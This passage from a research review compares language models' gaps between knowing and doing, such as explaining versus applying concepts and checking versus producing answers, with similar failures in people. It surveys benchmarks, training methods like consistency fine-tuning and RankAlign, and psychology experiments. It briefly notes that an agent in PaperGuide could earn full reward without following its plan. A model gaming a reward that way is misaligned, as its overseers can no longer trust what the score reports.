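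The paper attributes the gaps partly to averaged representations, which make 9.11 hard to treat as a number, and partly to the structure of a transformer. In each layer, attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the result. Given "43 × 78 =", attention can collect the two numbers and the multiplication sign, but it can only form weighted averages of them, so the feed-forward networks have to produce 3,354. The kind of network the paper analyzes can't multiply exactly, so the paper concludes that training makes it store answers to familiar problems. The paper also argues that next-token training has no mechanism that connects describing multiplication with doing it.

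The paper tested for this separation by writing each of 250 arithmetic problems in three forms. One began to explain a procedure ("To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts"), another was an equation, and the third was a sentence about a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days. LLaMA2-7B-chat's representations of the explanations formed a separate group from the other two. But the explanations also used different words, and only the equations and sentences stated the result. A model might well represent such different texts differently even if it used the same internal mechanisms to explain and to calculate.

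The argument about multiplication also has weaknesses. The answer is a whole number, so a close enough approximation can still lead to the right token. Claude 3.5 Haiku got an exact sum by combining an approximate total with an exact last digit. The paper also states that multiplication lies outside TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, but multiplying two whole numbers is well known to be in that class.

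Other evidence contradicts the paper's view that models have no general circuits for arithmetic. The Anthropic researchers found that the feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in tables of costs, astronomical records and academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume came out in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

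Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes another general method. The model in the paper adds two numbers by computing several remainders in parallel. For 6 + 8, it computes that the sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5, and 4 when divided by 10. The same calculations work for many pairs of numbers, so the model doesn't need to store a separate answer for each pair. But both examples concern addition, so models may still rely heavily on memorized patterns for long multiplications.

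A transformer's fixed number of layers limits its capacity to combine facts without written steps, but training strongly affects how much of that capacity it can use. Newer models do much better than older ones. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, unlike Claude's, so the author used a workaround and acknowledges a small chance that Gemini still used hidden reasoning. All the models were at or near chance on four-step questions.

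## Whether scale, reasoning and training close the gaps

Without writing out the steps, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answers about six times as many two-step questions as GPT-4 did. Such progress raises scores on almost every test, including both scores that researchers compare to measure a gap, so the gap shrinks only if the weaker ability improves more than the stronger one.

Here is an invented example in which three models define 100 concepts and then apply them:

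| Model | Defines correctly | Applies correctly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Larger | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Retrained | 70% | 65% | 5 points |

The larger model is better than the original at both tasks, but its gap is just as wide. The retrained model defines no more concepts than the original but applies many more, so its gap is smaller at equal skill in defining. A user might still prefer the larger model. A model that scored 99% and 97% on the two tasks would be harder to interpret, because a large gap isn't possible on a test that easy.

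### Larger models

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how a model's ability to check its own answers changes with the amount of computation used to train it. They tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on school and competition mathematics. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then scored them. The researchers removed the low-scoring answers and compared the accuracy of the rest with that of the full set. The difference is similar to the verifier gain that Lu and colleagues used, and a bigger difference means that the model can find more of its own mistakes.

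A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point this way. Song and colleagues therefore also calculated a relative gain for each question and averaged it:

relative gain = (accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before).

The relative gain is 0.2 both when filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 68% (0.08 / 0.40) and when it raises accuracy from 90% to 92% (0.02 / 0.10), although accuracy rises by eight points in the first case and two in the second.

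When the models wrote out their reasons before scoring an answer, the relative gain rose steadily, roughly in line with the logarithm of training computation, but the absolute gain did not. It was 0.6, 2.8, 2.0 and 2.1 points for Qwen-2 models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Song and colleagues found a likely reason by having models of different sizes check one another. Larger models caught more of the other models' mistakes, but their own mistakes were harder to catch. When a model checks its own answers, these two effects of size work against each other.

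The results also depended on the task. On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model's accuracy from 9% to 26%, but the three smaller models gained almost nothing. On trivia, filtering improved none of the Qwen-2 models by even one percentage point, although accuracy rose with model size, from 14% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 41% for the largest. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, so checking adds little.

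*The Future of Facts* seems to contradict this, because its models could often verify facts that they couldn't produce. But Song and colleagues' models judged only answers they had written themselves. *The Future of Facts* showed models the correct answer whether or not they would have written it, so a model got credit for recognizing it.

The eight open models in that study learned to verify invented facts before they could produce them. With more training on the same facts, production usually caught up, and faster in larger models. One of the smallest, Phi-4 Mini, still had a gap when that training ended. Training on unrelated facts then reopened or widened the gap, because the models' ability to produce the old facts collapsed while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

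GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same sequence with real facts. They could neither produce nor verify facts that few people write about, such as most old lottery results. They could verify but not reliably produce many older basketball scores, and they could do both for recent stock-market prices. A larger model or more training text can therefore open a gap as well as close one, because the model may become able to verify a fact that it still can't reliably produce. The smaller models in both families had wider gaps than the largest ones, and had kept more of their ability to accept true statements than of their ability to reject false ones.

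Larger models weren't reliably more self-consistent in tests by Li and colleagues. GPT-4 was no more consistent on average than GPT-3.5. The 30-billion-parameter version of Alpaca was more consistent than the 7-billion-parameter version when rewriting text in a given style (about 75% against 61%), but less consistent when giving harmless replies (52% against 58%).

In the bandit game, larger models were less prone to copying frequent choices but still explored too little. Schmied and colleagues showed Gemma 2 models game histories in which one button appeared repeatedly. The 2-billion-parameter model chose that button up to 96% of the time, even when another had given better rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it stuck to the best button it had already seen instead of exploring. In ordinary games with ten buttons, the smallest model tried about 40% of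 the buttons, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models both tried about 65%.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models seem well placed to close these gaps, since they can write down a definition and compare a case with it before they answer. Mancoridis and colleagues included several of them in their two self-grading tests, and the results point in opposite directions:

| Model | Reasoning model? | Incoherence score | Score on the automatic test |
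|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 0.03 | 0.66 |

Lower scores are better in both columns. The reasoning models almost never misjudged their own examples of the 32 fixed concepts. But they did worse than their counterparts on the automatic test, in which a model writes new exam questions, answers them and grades the answers. Without the correction for guessing, 25% of R1's verdicts differed from the expected ones, compared with 19% of V3's. The differences are too large to be explained by sampling error.

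One possible reason is that the automatic test gets harder as the model gets better. A model writes new questions only about exam questions it has answered correctly, so a stronger model starts from harder material and may write harder questions. It also has to plant a subtle error in each answer and then find it, so being better at planting errors makes its own grading harder. The strict grading prompt may also lead reasoning models to look longer for a flaw and reject answers that are basically right. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't test any of these explanations. A fairer comparison would have both models in a pair answer and grade the same questions.

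Comparing V3 with R1 is more informative than comparing GPT-4o with o3-mini, because DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model, while o3-mini is a small model rather than GPT-4o with reasoning added. In the define-and-use benchmark, R1 misclassified 23.5% of examples and V3 28.5%, a difference within the margin of error. They did about equally well at writing examples, but R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks and V3 only 36%. Reasoning made R1 much better at recognizing its own examples, but not better overall at using concepts it could define.

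The most detailed evidence on reasoning and action comes from a test of whether agents know when they need a tool. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, gave 18 models 1,076 tasks. Some tasks required outside tools, for example to get live data. Others, such as translating or summarizing, required none, and a third group mixed the two. Each model first had to name the tools that a task required, without carrying it out. In a separate run it did the task freely, and the researchers recorded which tools it used. They defined the gap as

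(share of tasks with right judgment and wrong action) − (share with wrong judgment and right action).

On tasks that required tools, the gap was 42.58 points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for its thinking version. Both versions named the right tools about 97% of the time, but the ordinary version then failed to use them properly in 44% of tasks, compared with 4% for the thinking version. The thinking version has a smaller gap at equal skill, like the retrained model in the invented example.

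The results were very different in the other two settings. On mixed tasks, the gap went from −4.35 to −9.16, but both numbers are small mainly because both versions were usually wrong about the tools and also used the wrong ones. On tasks that required no tools, the gap moved closer to zero, from −37.18 to 6.28, but the thinking version recognized that it needed no tool and then used one anyway in 20% of tasks, compared with 2% for the ordinary version.

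The subtraction also lets opposite errors cancel out. Over all the tasks, the ordinary version's gap averages −2.97 points, which looks like near-perfect agreement between judgment and action. The share of tasks in which a model judged correctly and then acted wrongly is more informative. The table gives it for three models, first without and then with thinking:

| Model | Tools required | Mixed | No tools required |
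|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 44% → 4% | 4% → 4% | 2% → 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% → 6% | 1% → 13% | 23% → 42% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8% → 7% | 12% → 12% | 27% → 27% |

The big improvement in the first cell is therefore unusual. DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model, judged correctly but acted wrongly in 45% of the tasks that required tools, about as often as Qwen3-235B without thinking. Some of the increases elsewhere occurred because thinking improved the models' judgment but not their actions, which gave them more chances to act against what they knew. GPT-5.5 had this problem on mixed tasks, where it named the right tools about 71% of the time but used the right ones only 15% of the time.

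A wrong action in the last column may not matter much to a user. An agent that looks up a translation it could have written itself wastes time and money but can still translate well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking completed 96% of the tasks that required no tools. The failures on tasks that required tools are more serious because an agent that skips a necessary lookup has to guess.

Reasoning helps least when the model lacks a fact it needs. In *The Future of Facts*, more reasoning effort hardly changed how often GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 produced or verified facts correctly, though it made GPT-5.4 more likely to accept both true and false statements. Writing out steps can help a model use what it has learned, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a basketball score.

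### Training a model to agree with itself

Li and colleagues proposed a direct remedy called consistency fine-tuning, which requires no correct answers. It works in rounds:

1. The model answers a large set of questions.
2. In separate queries, it judges its answers.
3. The researchers throw out every pair in which the verdict contradicts the answer.
4. They train the original model to reproduce both the answers and the verdicts in the remaining pairs.
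5. They use the newly trained model to produce a larger set of consistent pairs, and train the original model again on those.

The idea is that an answer is more likely to be right if the model also approves it, so the surviving pairs should be better than average. In symbols, the training raises

log p(answer | question) + log p(verdict | request to check)

averaged over the consistent pairs.

The paper's abstract reports that this raised Alpaca-30B's consistency from 60% to 93%. When the model could write out its steps on the arithmetic tasks, as it could in the later measurements, consistency started at 65% and rose to 86% after one round, 93% after two and 94% after three. As a control, the researchers trained the same model on all its pairs, including the contradictory ones. Consistency stayed at 63%, so the improvement came from the filtering rather than the extra training.

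Accuracy improved as well, but mostly in the first round. The task of changing one number in a sum shows what can happen after that:

| | Consistency | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71% | 44% |
| Round 1 | 82% | 63% |
| Round 2 | 97% | 63% |
| Round 3 | 97% | 48% |

By the third round, the model had lost most of its accuracy gain but was as consistent as ever. If both columns describe the same answers, it must have approved nearly nine in ten of its own wrong answers. But the columns may come from different prompts, so this calculation is a reason for concern rather than a firm result.

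RankAlign, the training method that Rodriguez and colleagues propose, compares two question–answer pairs at a time. Suppose a model is more likely to write "mammal" after "A poodle is a kind of" than to write "fruit" after "A carrot is a kind of." The training then pushes the model to say "Yes" with more confidence when asked whether a poodle is a mammal than when asked whether a carrot is a fruit. The loss for each comparison is

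L = −log σ(β [log p(Yes | A) − log p(Yes | B)]),

where A is the pair whose answer the model is more likely to write, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β controls how strongly the training reacts to a difference. With β = 1, this simplifies to

L = −log [p(Yes | A) / (p(Yes | A) + p(Yes | B))].

If the model says "Yes" to A with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.4, the loss is −log(0.8 / 1.2), or about 0.41. If the probabilities are swapped, the loss is about 1.10. The loss does not depend on which answer is true, so the method can train a model to answer "Yes" confidently to its own mistakes.

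RankAlign raised the correlation between the two sets of scores by 0.318 on average in tests on three small models, which the paper's abstract reports as closing the gap by 31.8%. For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation on questions about categories rose from 0.76 to 0.94, with little change in accuracy. On trivia, it rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the model became much worse at the task. It accepted 64% of the right answers before training and only 40% afterward, and the right answer dropped far down its ranking of likely words. The two Llama models kept most of their ability to produce answers, so this damage isn't inevitable.

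Rodriguez and colleagues also tried an adapted version of consistency fine-tuning. The correlation for Gemma-2-2B fell slightly on categories, from 0.76 to 0.73, and hardly changed on trivia. Training a model to approve the answers it gives may not improve how it scores the other answers.

### Whether the training carries over

Li and colleagues trained a model to be consistent with itself on some concepts, then tested it on writing styles, trivia questions and categories of harmful question that the training hadn't covered. Its consistency was 15 to 21 percentage points higher than before training, which is good evidence that the training transfers to closely related material.

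RankAlign also worked when the test questions about categories shared no words with the training questions, raising the correlation from 0.76 to 0.93. Transfer between tasks was less reliable. Training Gemma-2-2B on categories raised its correlation on synonyms by 0.13, but training it on trivia lowered its correlation on categories by 0.20. Training Llama-3.2-3B on trivia left its correlation on categories almost unchanged.

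All these tests compare answers with verdicts. They don't show whether a model trained to be consistent about writing styles would also be consistent about game theory, or whether it would become better at following the definitions it gives.

### Training on results

An agent can also improve by learning from the results of its actions. Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely if they lead to higher rewards. They had Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters write out their reasoning and play bandit games, and penalized replies without a valid action. The games came from a pool of 512 so that the models couldn't memorize which button gave the highest reward.

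Both models lost less reward after training. In games with ten buttons, the smaller model tried 12 percentage points more of the buttons than before, though it still explored too little. Adding a bonus point each time it tried a new button raised the share of buttons it tried from about 50% to 70%. Written reasoning mattered a lot, since a model trained without it barely matched an untrained model that could use it.

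Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing–doing gap, but they measured that gap in the untrained 27-billion-parameter model and report no measurement after training. A smaller gap would explain the increased exploration and higher rewards after training, but so could a habit of trying new buttons regardless of the scores the model computes.

Another of their experiments makes this second possibility more plausible. They trained two versions of a model to imitate 32,000 games played by the UCB rule, one on the actions and the calculations behind them, and the other on the actions alone. Both did about as well as UCB. The second version wrote no calculations, so it had learned to do the right thing without explaining it, like Ryle's clever cook.

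Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGuide*, trained small models to search scientific papers for answers by writing a plan and then carrying it out. They describe the method as a way to narrow the knowing–doing gap, because small agents often correctly work out that the answer is somewhere else and then repeat a useless search anyway. Their models with 3 and 7 billion parameters became more efficient without losing accuracy. However, the rewards depend on whether the final answer is right and on how confidently the model writes its plan. They don't measure whether the model's actions follow the plan, so an agent could earn the full reward by reaching the answer some other way.

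### Training a model to check its work

A model that can recognize its mistakes might improve by training on the answers it approves. Song and colleagues tried this with Qwen-1.5 models on school mathematics. Accuracy rose at first, but the gain from checking fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of training, at about the same rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. This closed the gap between checking and generating in one sense, but only because the models could no longer tell their remaining wrong answers from their right ones. Their answers also became less varied, and after several rounds a large batch of attempts at a question was less likely than before to include a right answer.

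In the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved more than filtering could explain, because they also learned to write their answers in the format the test required.

The alternative is to train the model on correct verdicts. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) finds that training a model to solve problems doesn't make it correspondingly better at checking its own solutions, even on the same task. Training it to check its solutions, however, makes it about as good at solving problems as ordinary training does, and it reasons more efficiently. Training on both together makes the model better at both solving and checking than training on solving alone.

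This asymmetry helps explain why better scores haven't removed the gaps. Most training for mathematics rewards a correct final answer, which does little to teach a model to judge its own reasoning well. The problem is more serious for proofs, because a model can reach a true conclusion through a faulty argument.

DeepSeek tried to fix this with DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. It first trained a verifier to grade written proofs and identify their flaws, with a second check on whether those flaws were real. It then trained a model to write proofs, using the verifier's grades as rewards. The model also had to assess its own proof, and it received a higher reward for identifying a flaw than for wrongly declaring the proof correct. Unlike consistency fine-tuning and RankAlign, this method rewards accuracy as well as agreement. However, the verifier is also a language model and can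 miss mistakes.

### Proof checkers and the models of late 2026

By late 2026, language models had solved well-known open problems in mathematics, so they can clearly apply difficult concepts correctly over long arguments. But solving a problem doesn't show that a model can judge its own proof, because the system around it may do the judging, as a separate checker did for OpenAI's 11 faulty preprints.

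A formal proof checker provides stronger verification. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small conventional program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the model has misapplied a definition, the program rejects the proof and the model can try again. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, since a correct proof of the wrong statement would pass.

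With such a checker, a model that judges its own work poorly can still be part of a system that hardly ever accepts a false proof, though the gap in the model itself remains. The method works only where someone can write the standard of correctness as rules for a program. That is possible for a payoff table in game theory and nearly possible for syllables in a haiku, but much harder for an interpretation of a story or a choice between two cancer treatments.

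Measurements of the gaps have fallen behind the models. The tests closest to the present cover models from 2026, but each leaves out part of what a full measurement would need:

| Gap | Recent test | Some of the models | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining–applying | KLEAR | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Whether the model can state the rule it misapplies |
| Generation–understanding | GENIUS | Nano Banana Pro | Text, and people who do both tasks |
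| Generator–validator | *The Future of Facts* | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 | The model's verdicts on its own answers |
| Knowing–doing | *From Knowing to Acting* | GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4 | Tasks in which acting wrongly has serious results |

Nobody seems to have run current flagship models on the define-and-use benchmark, the 13-dataset comparison of writing and selecting, or the test in which GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time. The gaps measured in those studies could have narrowed a lot since then, and models' progress in mathematics makes that likely for concepts with exact definitions.

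Mancoridis and colleagues published their examples and labels, so anyone could rerun the classification task. But a model trained after 2025 may have seen the answers and could score well by recalling them. A useful repeat would therefore need new poems, games and posts, and this time a group of people should take the same test.

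## How often people show the same gaps

Nobody seems to have tested people on the define-and-use benchmark. To argue that its questions weren't too hard, Mancoridis and colleagues pointed to mistakes that, in their judgment, a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. Some evidence for testing that claim comes from recent studies that gave people and models the same problems. More comes from older experiments on people alone, in which participants failed to use something they knew or rejected arguments they had written themselves.

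### The same problems for people and models

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with a blank and two ways to fill it. Each scenario came in two forms. In one form, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the participant fills in whether the soup gets warmer or colder. In the other, Ali turns on the stove, the soup gets colder, and the participant fills in where the soup was. Both questions depend on the same knowledge, that a stove heats only what is on it.

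People chose the right answer 71% of the time. They were good at saying where the soup must have been, but often wrong about what would happen to it. They could also say where Ali must be for a push to move a wagon, but when the scenario put Ali inside the wagon, they were usually wrong about whether pushing would move it.

People's accuracy also varied with details that shouldn't matter. If something is north of you and you turn around, it is still north of you, however far away it is. People answered such questions correctly 64% of the time for distant things like cities and 58% of the time for nearby things like paintings.

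The human error rate is 0.29 / 0.5 = 0.58 after correcting for guessing between two options. Mancoridis and colleagues reported a similar rate, 0.55, for models sorting examples of concepts the models had defined. The questions were too different for this similarity to mean much, but the human result shows that people can score this badly on material they know well.

Inattention doesn't explain most of the errors. Later in the session, Studdiford and Lupyan repeated the questions that people in a second group of 70 had missed. People tended to make the same mistakes again and even defended them. Some of the questions may be ambiguous, though. Soup on a table gets colder only if it starts out warm, and someone who assumes otherwise will give the same "wrong" answer twice. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge some ambiguity, but they asked only which option was more likely.

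This kind of inconsistency is also common in people. The strongest models scored higher than people, with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2, but their mistakes were less like people's. The closest match was Gemma-4-12b, a small open model that scored 61%, which was lower than people. Its results across 22 combinations of topic and question form had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy.

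Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching. They have direct evidence only for the models, because changing neurons that respond to a scenario's specific content affected how human-like the answers were. They couldn't run that experiment on people, who may make similar mistakes for other reasons. However, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models don't react as people do when a small rewording changes a question's meaning.

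None of these participants had to state a principle, so the experiment doesn't measure a gap between explaining and applying. An earlier experiment by Lupyan comes closer. People who could correctly state how to tell odd numbers from even ones were slow to judge that 798 is even, and often called it odd. Many who got it right still said 798 is "less even" than 400.

People who state the rule for even numbers and then call 798 odd are breaking a rule as short and decisive as the rule for a haiku. If asked, they would presumably agree that 8 is even. They would then have done what GPT-4o did with its poem, which was to give the right rule, use it wrongly and then judge the detail correctly. The claim that no human would do this is therefore too strong, though people plausibly do it less often, and mostly when judging at a glance.

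### Rules and solutions on the same puzzles

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) compared how well people and models state a rule and apply it. They used 480 puzzles from the ConceptARC set. Each puzzle shows a few grids of colored cells before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change, put it into words and apply it to a new grid. The human answers came from an earlier online study in which people saw the puzzles as pictures. Models received the puzzles either as pictures or as tables of numbers representing colors.

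A solver can produce the right grid from the wrong idea. In one puzzle, the answer was the color in the middle of a row, and a person wrote exactly that. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the rarest values, sorted them and took the second smallest, which happened to give the same answer. The researchers judged whether each rule captured the idea that the puzzle's designers had in mind:

| | Right grids | Right grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
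|---|---|---|
| People (pictures) | 73% | 7% |
| o3 (numbers) | 76% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (numbers) | 60% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (numbers) | 55% | 19% |

The difference in the last column is probably real, but its size is uncertain. For another 19% of people's correct grids, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those people had relied on unintended patterns, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. Models could also use shortcuts with the number codes, such as sorting, that people didn't have with pictures.

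When given pictures, the models had the opposite difficulty. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but drew only 29.2% of the grids correctly, so it must have stated the right rule and produced a wrong grid in at least 10.8% of the puzzles. The same subtraction gives minimums of 7.5% for Claude and 17.7% for Gemini.

A matching figure for people can't be calculated, because the original study recorded their rules only when their grids were right. People got 27% of the grids wrong, and they might have understood the rule in all of those cases or in none. Their gap between explaining and applying on these puzzles could therefore be anywhere from zero to 27%, a range that includes every model's minimum.

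*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) extends the idea to five uses of a rule. Models had to write a program for the rule behind a puzzle, classify examples, create a new example, repair a faulty one and work backward from a finished grid. On 400 well-known puzzles, five models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew the right grid 63% to 89% of the time, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. They often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five only 1% to 8% of the time.

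Even occasional mistakes add up over five tests. A human baseline would show how much of the drop to expect, but *PotARCin* doesn't include one. Two or three members of the research team tried each new puzzle, and the team kept it if at least one of them drew the right grid. This shows that people can solve the puzzles, but not that the same people could also classify, repair and reverse the examples.

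For *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), jurors from the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, graded models' solutions to problems about unfamiliar languages. The strongest models reached medal level, but they and other models sometimes analyzed the same feature of a language in different and occasionally contradictory ways. This stood out to the jurors compared with the human solutions they usually grade. The models also wrote more than contestants and explained each part of a problem separately, so they had more chances to contradict themselves. The comparison is based on the jurors' impressions rather than counts, and the contestants are unusually good at this kind of problem.

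### Knowledge that stays unused

The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead complained in his 1916 lecture *The Aims of Education* that schools taught children "inert ideas," which they took in without using, testing or combining. Psychologists later used the term "inert knowledge" for things a person can recall when asked but doesn't think of when they would help.

The classic demonstration is in *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980). A doctor has to destroy a tumor with rays, but rays strong enough to kill the tumor will also kill the healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. Only four of the 50 students who tried the problem without help thought of this.

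Other students first memorized three stories. In one of them, a general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it are mined and will explode under a large force. The general splits the army into small groups, which arrive by different roads at the same time. The students then tried the tumor problem. The researchers told some of them that one of the stories might contain a hint, without saying which:

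| | Students | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| With the hint | 12 | 92% |
| Without the hint | 15 | 20% |

Memory didn't explain the difference, since the first group had recalled an average of 32.1 of the 43 points in the general's story and the second group 33.5. Two of the three students who succeeded without the hint gave only partial solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps only one of the 15 had noticed the connection.

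These groups were tiny, but a second experiment with 37 students showed a similar, smaller effect. The students memorized only the general's story, some before seeing the tumor problem and others after a first attempt at it. After they had memorized the story and tried the problem without a hint, 43% had found the solution, and the hint raised this to 76%. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the basic experiment and again found that students did significantly better with a hint.

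People don't always need a hint to apply related material to a problem. Christensen and Schunn (2005) let participants get stuck on puzzles and later showed them related material without pointing out the connection. The participants' performance improved, so they must sometimes have noticed the connection by themselves.

Gick and Holyoak's unprompted students are not good examples of human potemkins, because they faced a different difficulty from the models in the define-and-use benchmark. Nobody told these students which idea they needed, whereas the benchmark's prompts name the concept, such as a slant rhyme or the sunk cost fallacy. A fairer comparison is with the students who received the hint, most of whom succeeded. The unprompted students are more like the models in KLEAR, a test built from Korean exam questions, because those models corrected most of their easier mistakes once the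 prompt included the relevant facts.

Even with a hint, people sometimes fail to apply an idea they already have. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 45 students had to solve the general's problem themselves, and 22 of them thought of splitting up the army. The researchers then suggested using the first problem as a guide to the second and let students look back at their answers. Only nine of the 22 applied their own idea to the rays.

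### Misconceptions that survive training

Physics teachers have documented a more persistent failure. The Force Concept Inventory, which David Hestenes and colleagues published in 1992, is a multiple-choice test of basic mechanics that requires no calculation. One question is about a collision between a large truck and a small car. Physics students can usually recite Newton's third law, under which the two exert equal forces on each other, but many still answer that the truck exerts the greater force.

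Ordinary teaching changes these answers little. Richard Hake's 1998 survey of 62 introductory courses compared students' scores before and after a course. Traditionally taught classes achieved, on average, 23% of the possible improvement.

Practice doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Eunsook Kim and Sung-Jae Pak reported in 2002 on 27 Korean physics students who had each solved between 300 and 2,900 textbook problems, about 1,500 on average. The students handled formulas and mathematics well but still had many of the familiar difficulties with basic mechanics. The number of problems they had solved had little relation to how well they understood the concepts. With only 27 students, the study could have missed a modest benefit from practice.

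These results support the objection in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* that students can pass exams by memorizing definitions and standard types of problem. An exam made of such problems isn't a keystone even for people. The Force Concept Inventory comes closer because its wrong options are misconceptions that physics teachers have learned to expect.

Most of these students resemble Ana, who consistently wrote 5-8-5 haikus. They believe that bigger or more active things exert more force, and this belief predicts their answers to new questions. It comes from everyday experience and competes with what they learned in class. A model that gets the truck question wrong may have picked up the same belief from human writing, but a model that says the forces are equal for a truck and unequal for a bus would have a different problem. To tell these cases apart, a tester would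 need to check whether the model's mistakes follow one rule.

Experts can also fail to use what they know. In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a questionnaire they gave to 84 people at professional meetings of psychologists. Respondents imagined an experiment on 20 people with a statistically significant result, z = 2.23, where z measures how far a result lies from what chance alone would produce. They then estimated the probability that a repeat with 10 people would also be significant on a one-sided test.

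The median answer was 0.85. If the first result reflects the true size of the effect, the expected result for half as many people is

2.23 × √(10/20) ≈ 1.58,

which is just under the 1.645 needed for significance. The probability of success is therefore slightly below one half, and Tversky and Kahneman put it at 0.48. Only nine of the 84 gave an answer between 0.40 and 0.60.

People who run experiments for a living can usually do this calculation, or at least follow it. But the questionnaire asked for a judgment, and most respondents probably gave one without calculating. Their answers are therefore comparable to those of a model that has to answer immediately. They are a poor match for a model that writes out its reasoning and still gets the answer wrong, because they don't show what trained researchers would do with ten minutes to work on paper.

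### Producing and understanding language

People usually understand more language than they can produce. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 children by Bornstein and Hendricks, who found that children typically understand forms of language before they can produce them. This fits the assumption behind the generative AI paradox, that people can recognize more than they can make. The support is only indirect, since learning words as a toddler is very different from judging news summaries as an adult.

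Adults don't produce and interpret language in quite the same way either. The verb in a sentence such as "Anna amazed Beth because she..." affects who readers think "she" is, but it doesn't affect speakers' choice of a pronoun in the same way. Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, found a similar difference in some language models, more often in larger ones, though it also depended on the wording of the prompt. This difference isn't considered a failure in people, and a model that followed exactly the same pattern when using and interpreting pronouns would be more uniform than a human speaker.

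### Rejecting one's own argument

People rarely contradict themselves about simple arithmetic such as 7 + 8, but they can reject an argument they wrote a few minutes earlier. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) gave five short logic problems to 237 Americans recruited online. For each problem, participants chose one of five answers and explained their choice. They then saw all the problems again, each with an answer and an argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their answers.

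For one problem, the researchers falsely told participants that they had originally chosen a different answer, and presented their real answer and argument as someone else's. Afterward, 53% said they had noticed the deception. Among those who hadn't, 56% rejected their own argument. In a second experiment with 174 people, the rate was 58%.

These percentages leave out everyone who claimed to have noticed the switch. Of all participants, 25% in the first experiment and 29% in the second rejected their own argument without realizing it was theirs. The people who missed the switch had also done worse on the problem. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had chosen the right answer said they had noticed the switch, compared with 41% of the others.

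The rejections were fairly sensible. People who missed the switch turned down their own arguments more often when the answer was wrong:

| | Argued for a wrong answer | Argued for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 66% rejected | 41% rejected |
| Second experiment | 69% rejected | 43% rejected |

As a result, the share of these people with the right answer rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment. Seeing the problem twice doesn't seem to be enough to cause this increase. In the second experiment, participants gave a quick answer, then had to justify it and could change it. They changed 13% of their right answers and 17% of their wrong ones, so justifying an answer hardly helped them find their mistakes.

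Trouche and colleagues conclude that people are lazy critics of their own arguments and better critics of other people's. But besides attributing participants' arguments to someone else, the trick gave them a different answer and told them it was theirs. Anyone who simply stuck with that answer would have rejected the argument without reading it. And when participants' real answer was wrong, the one they were given was right, and some may have recognized it as right on its own merits.

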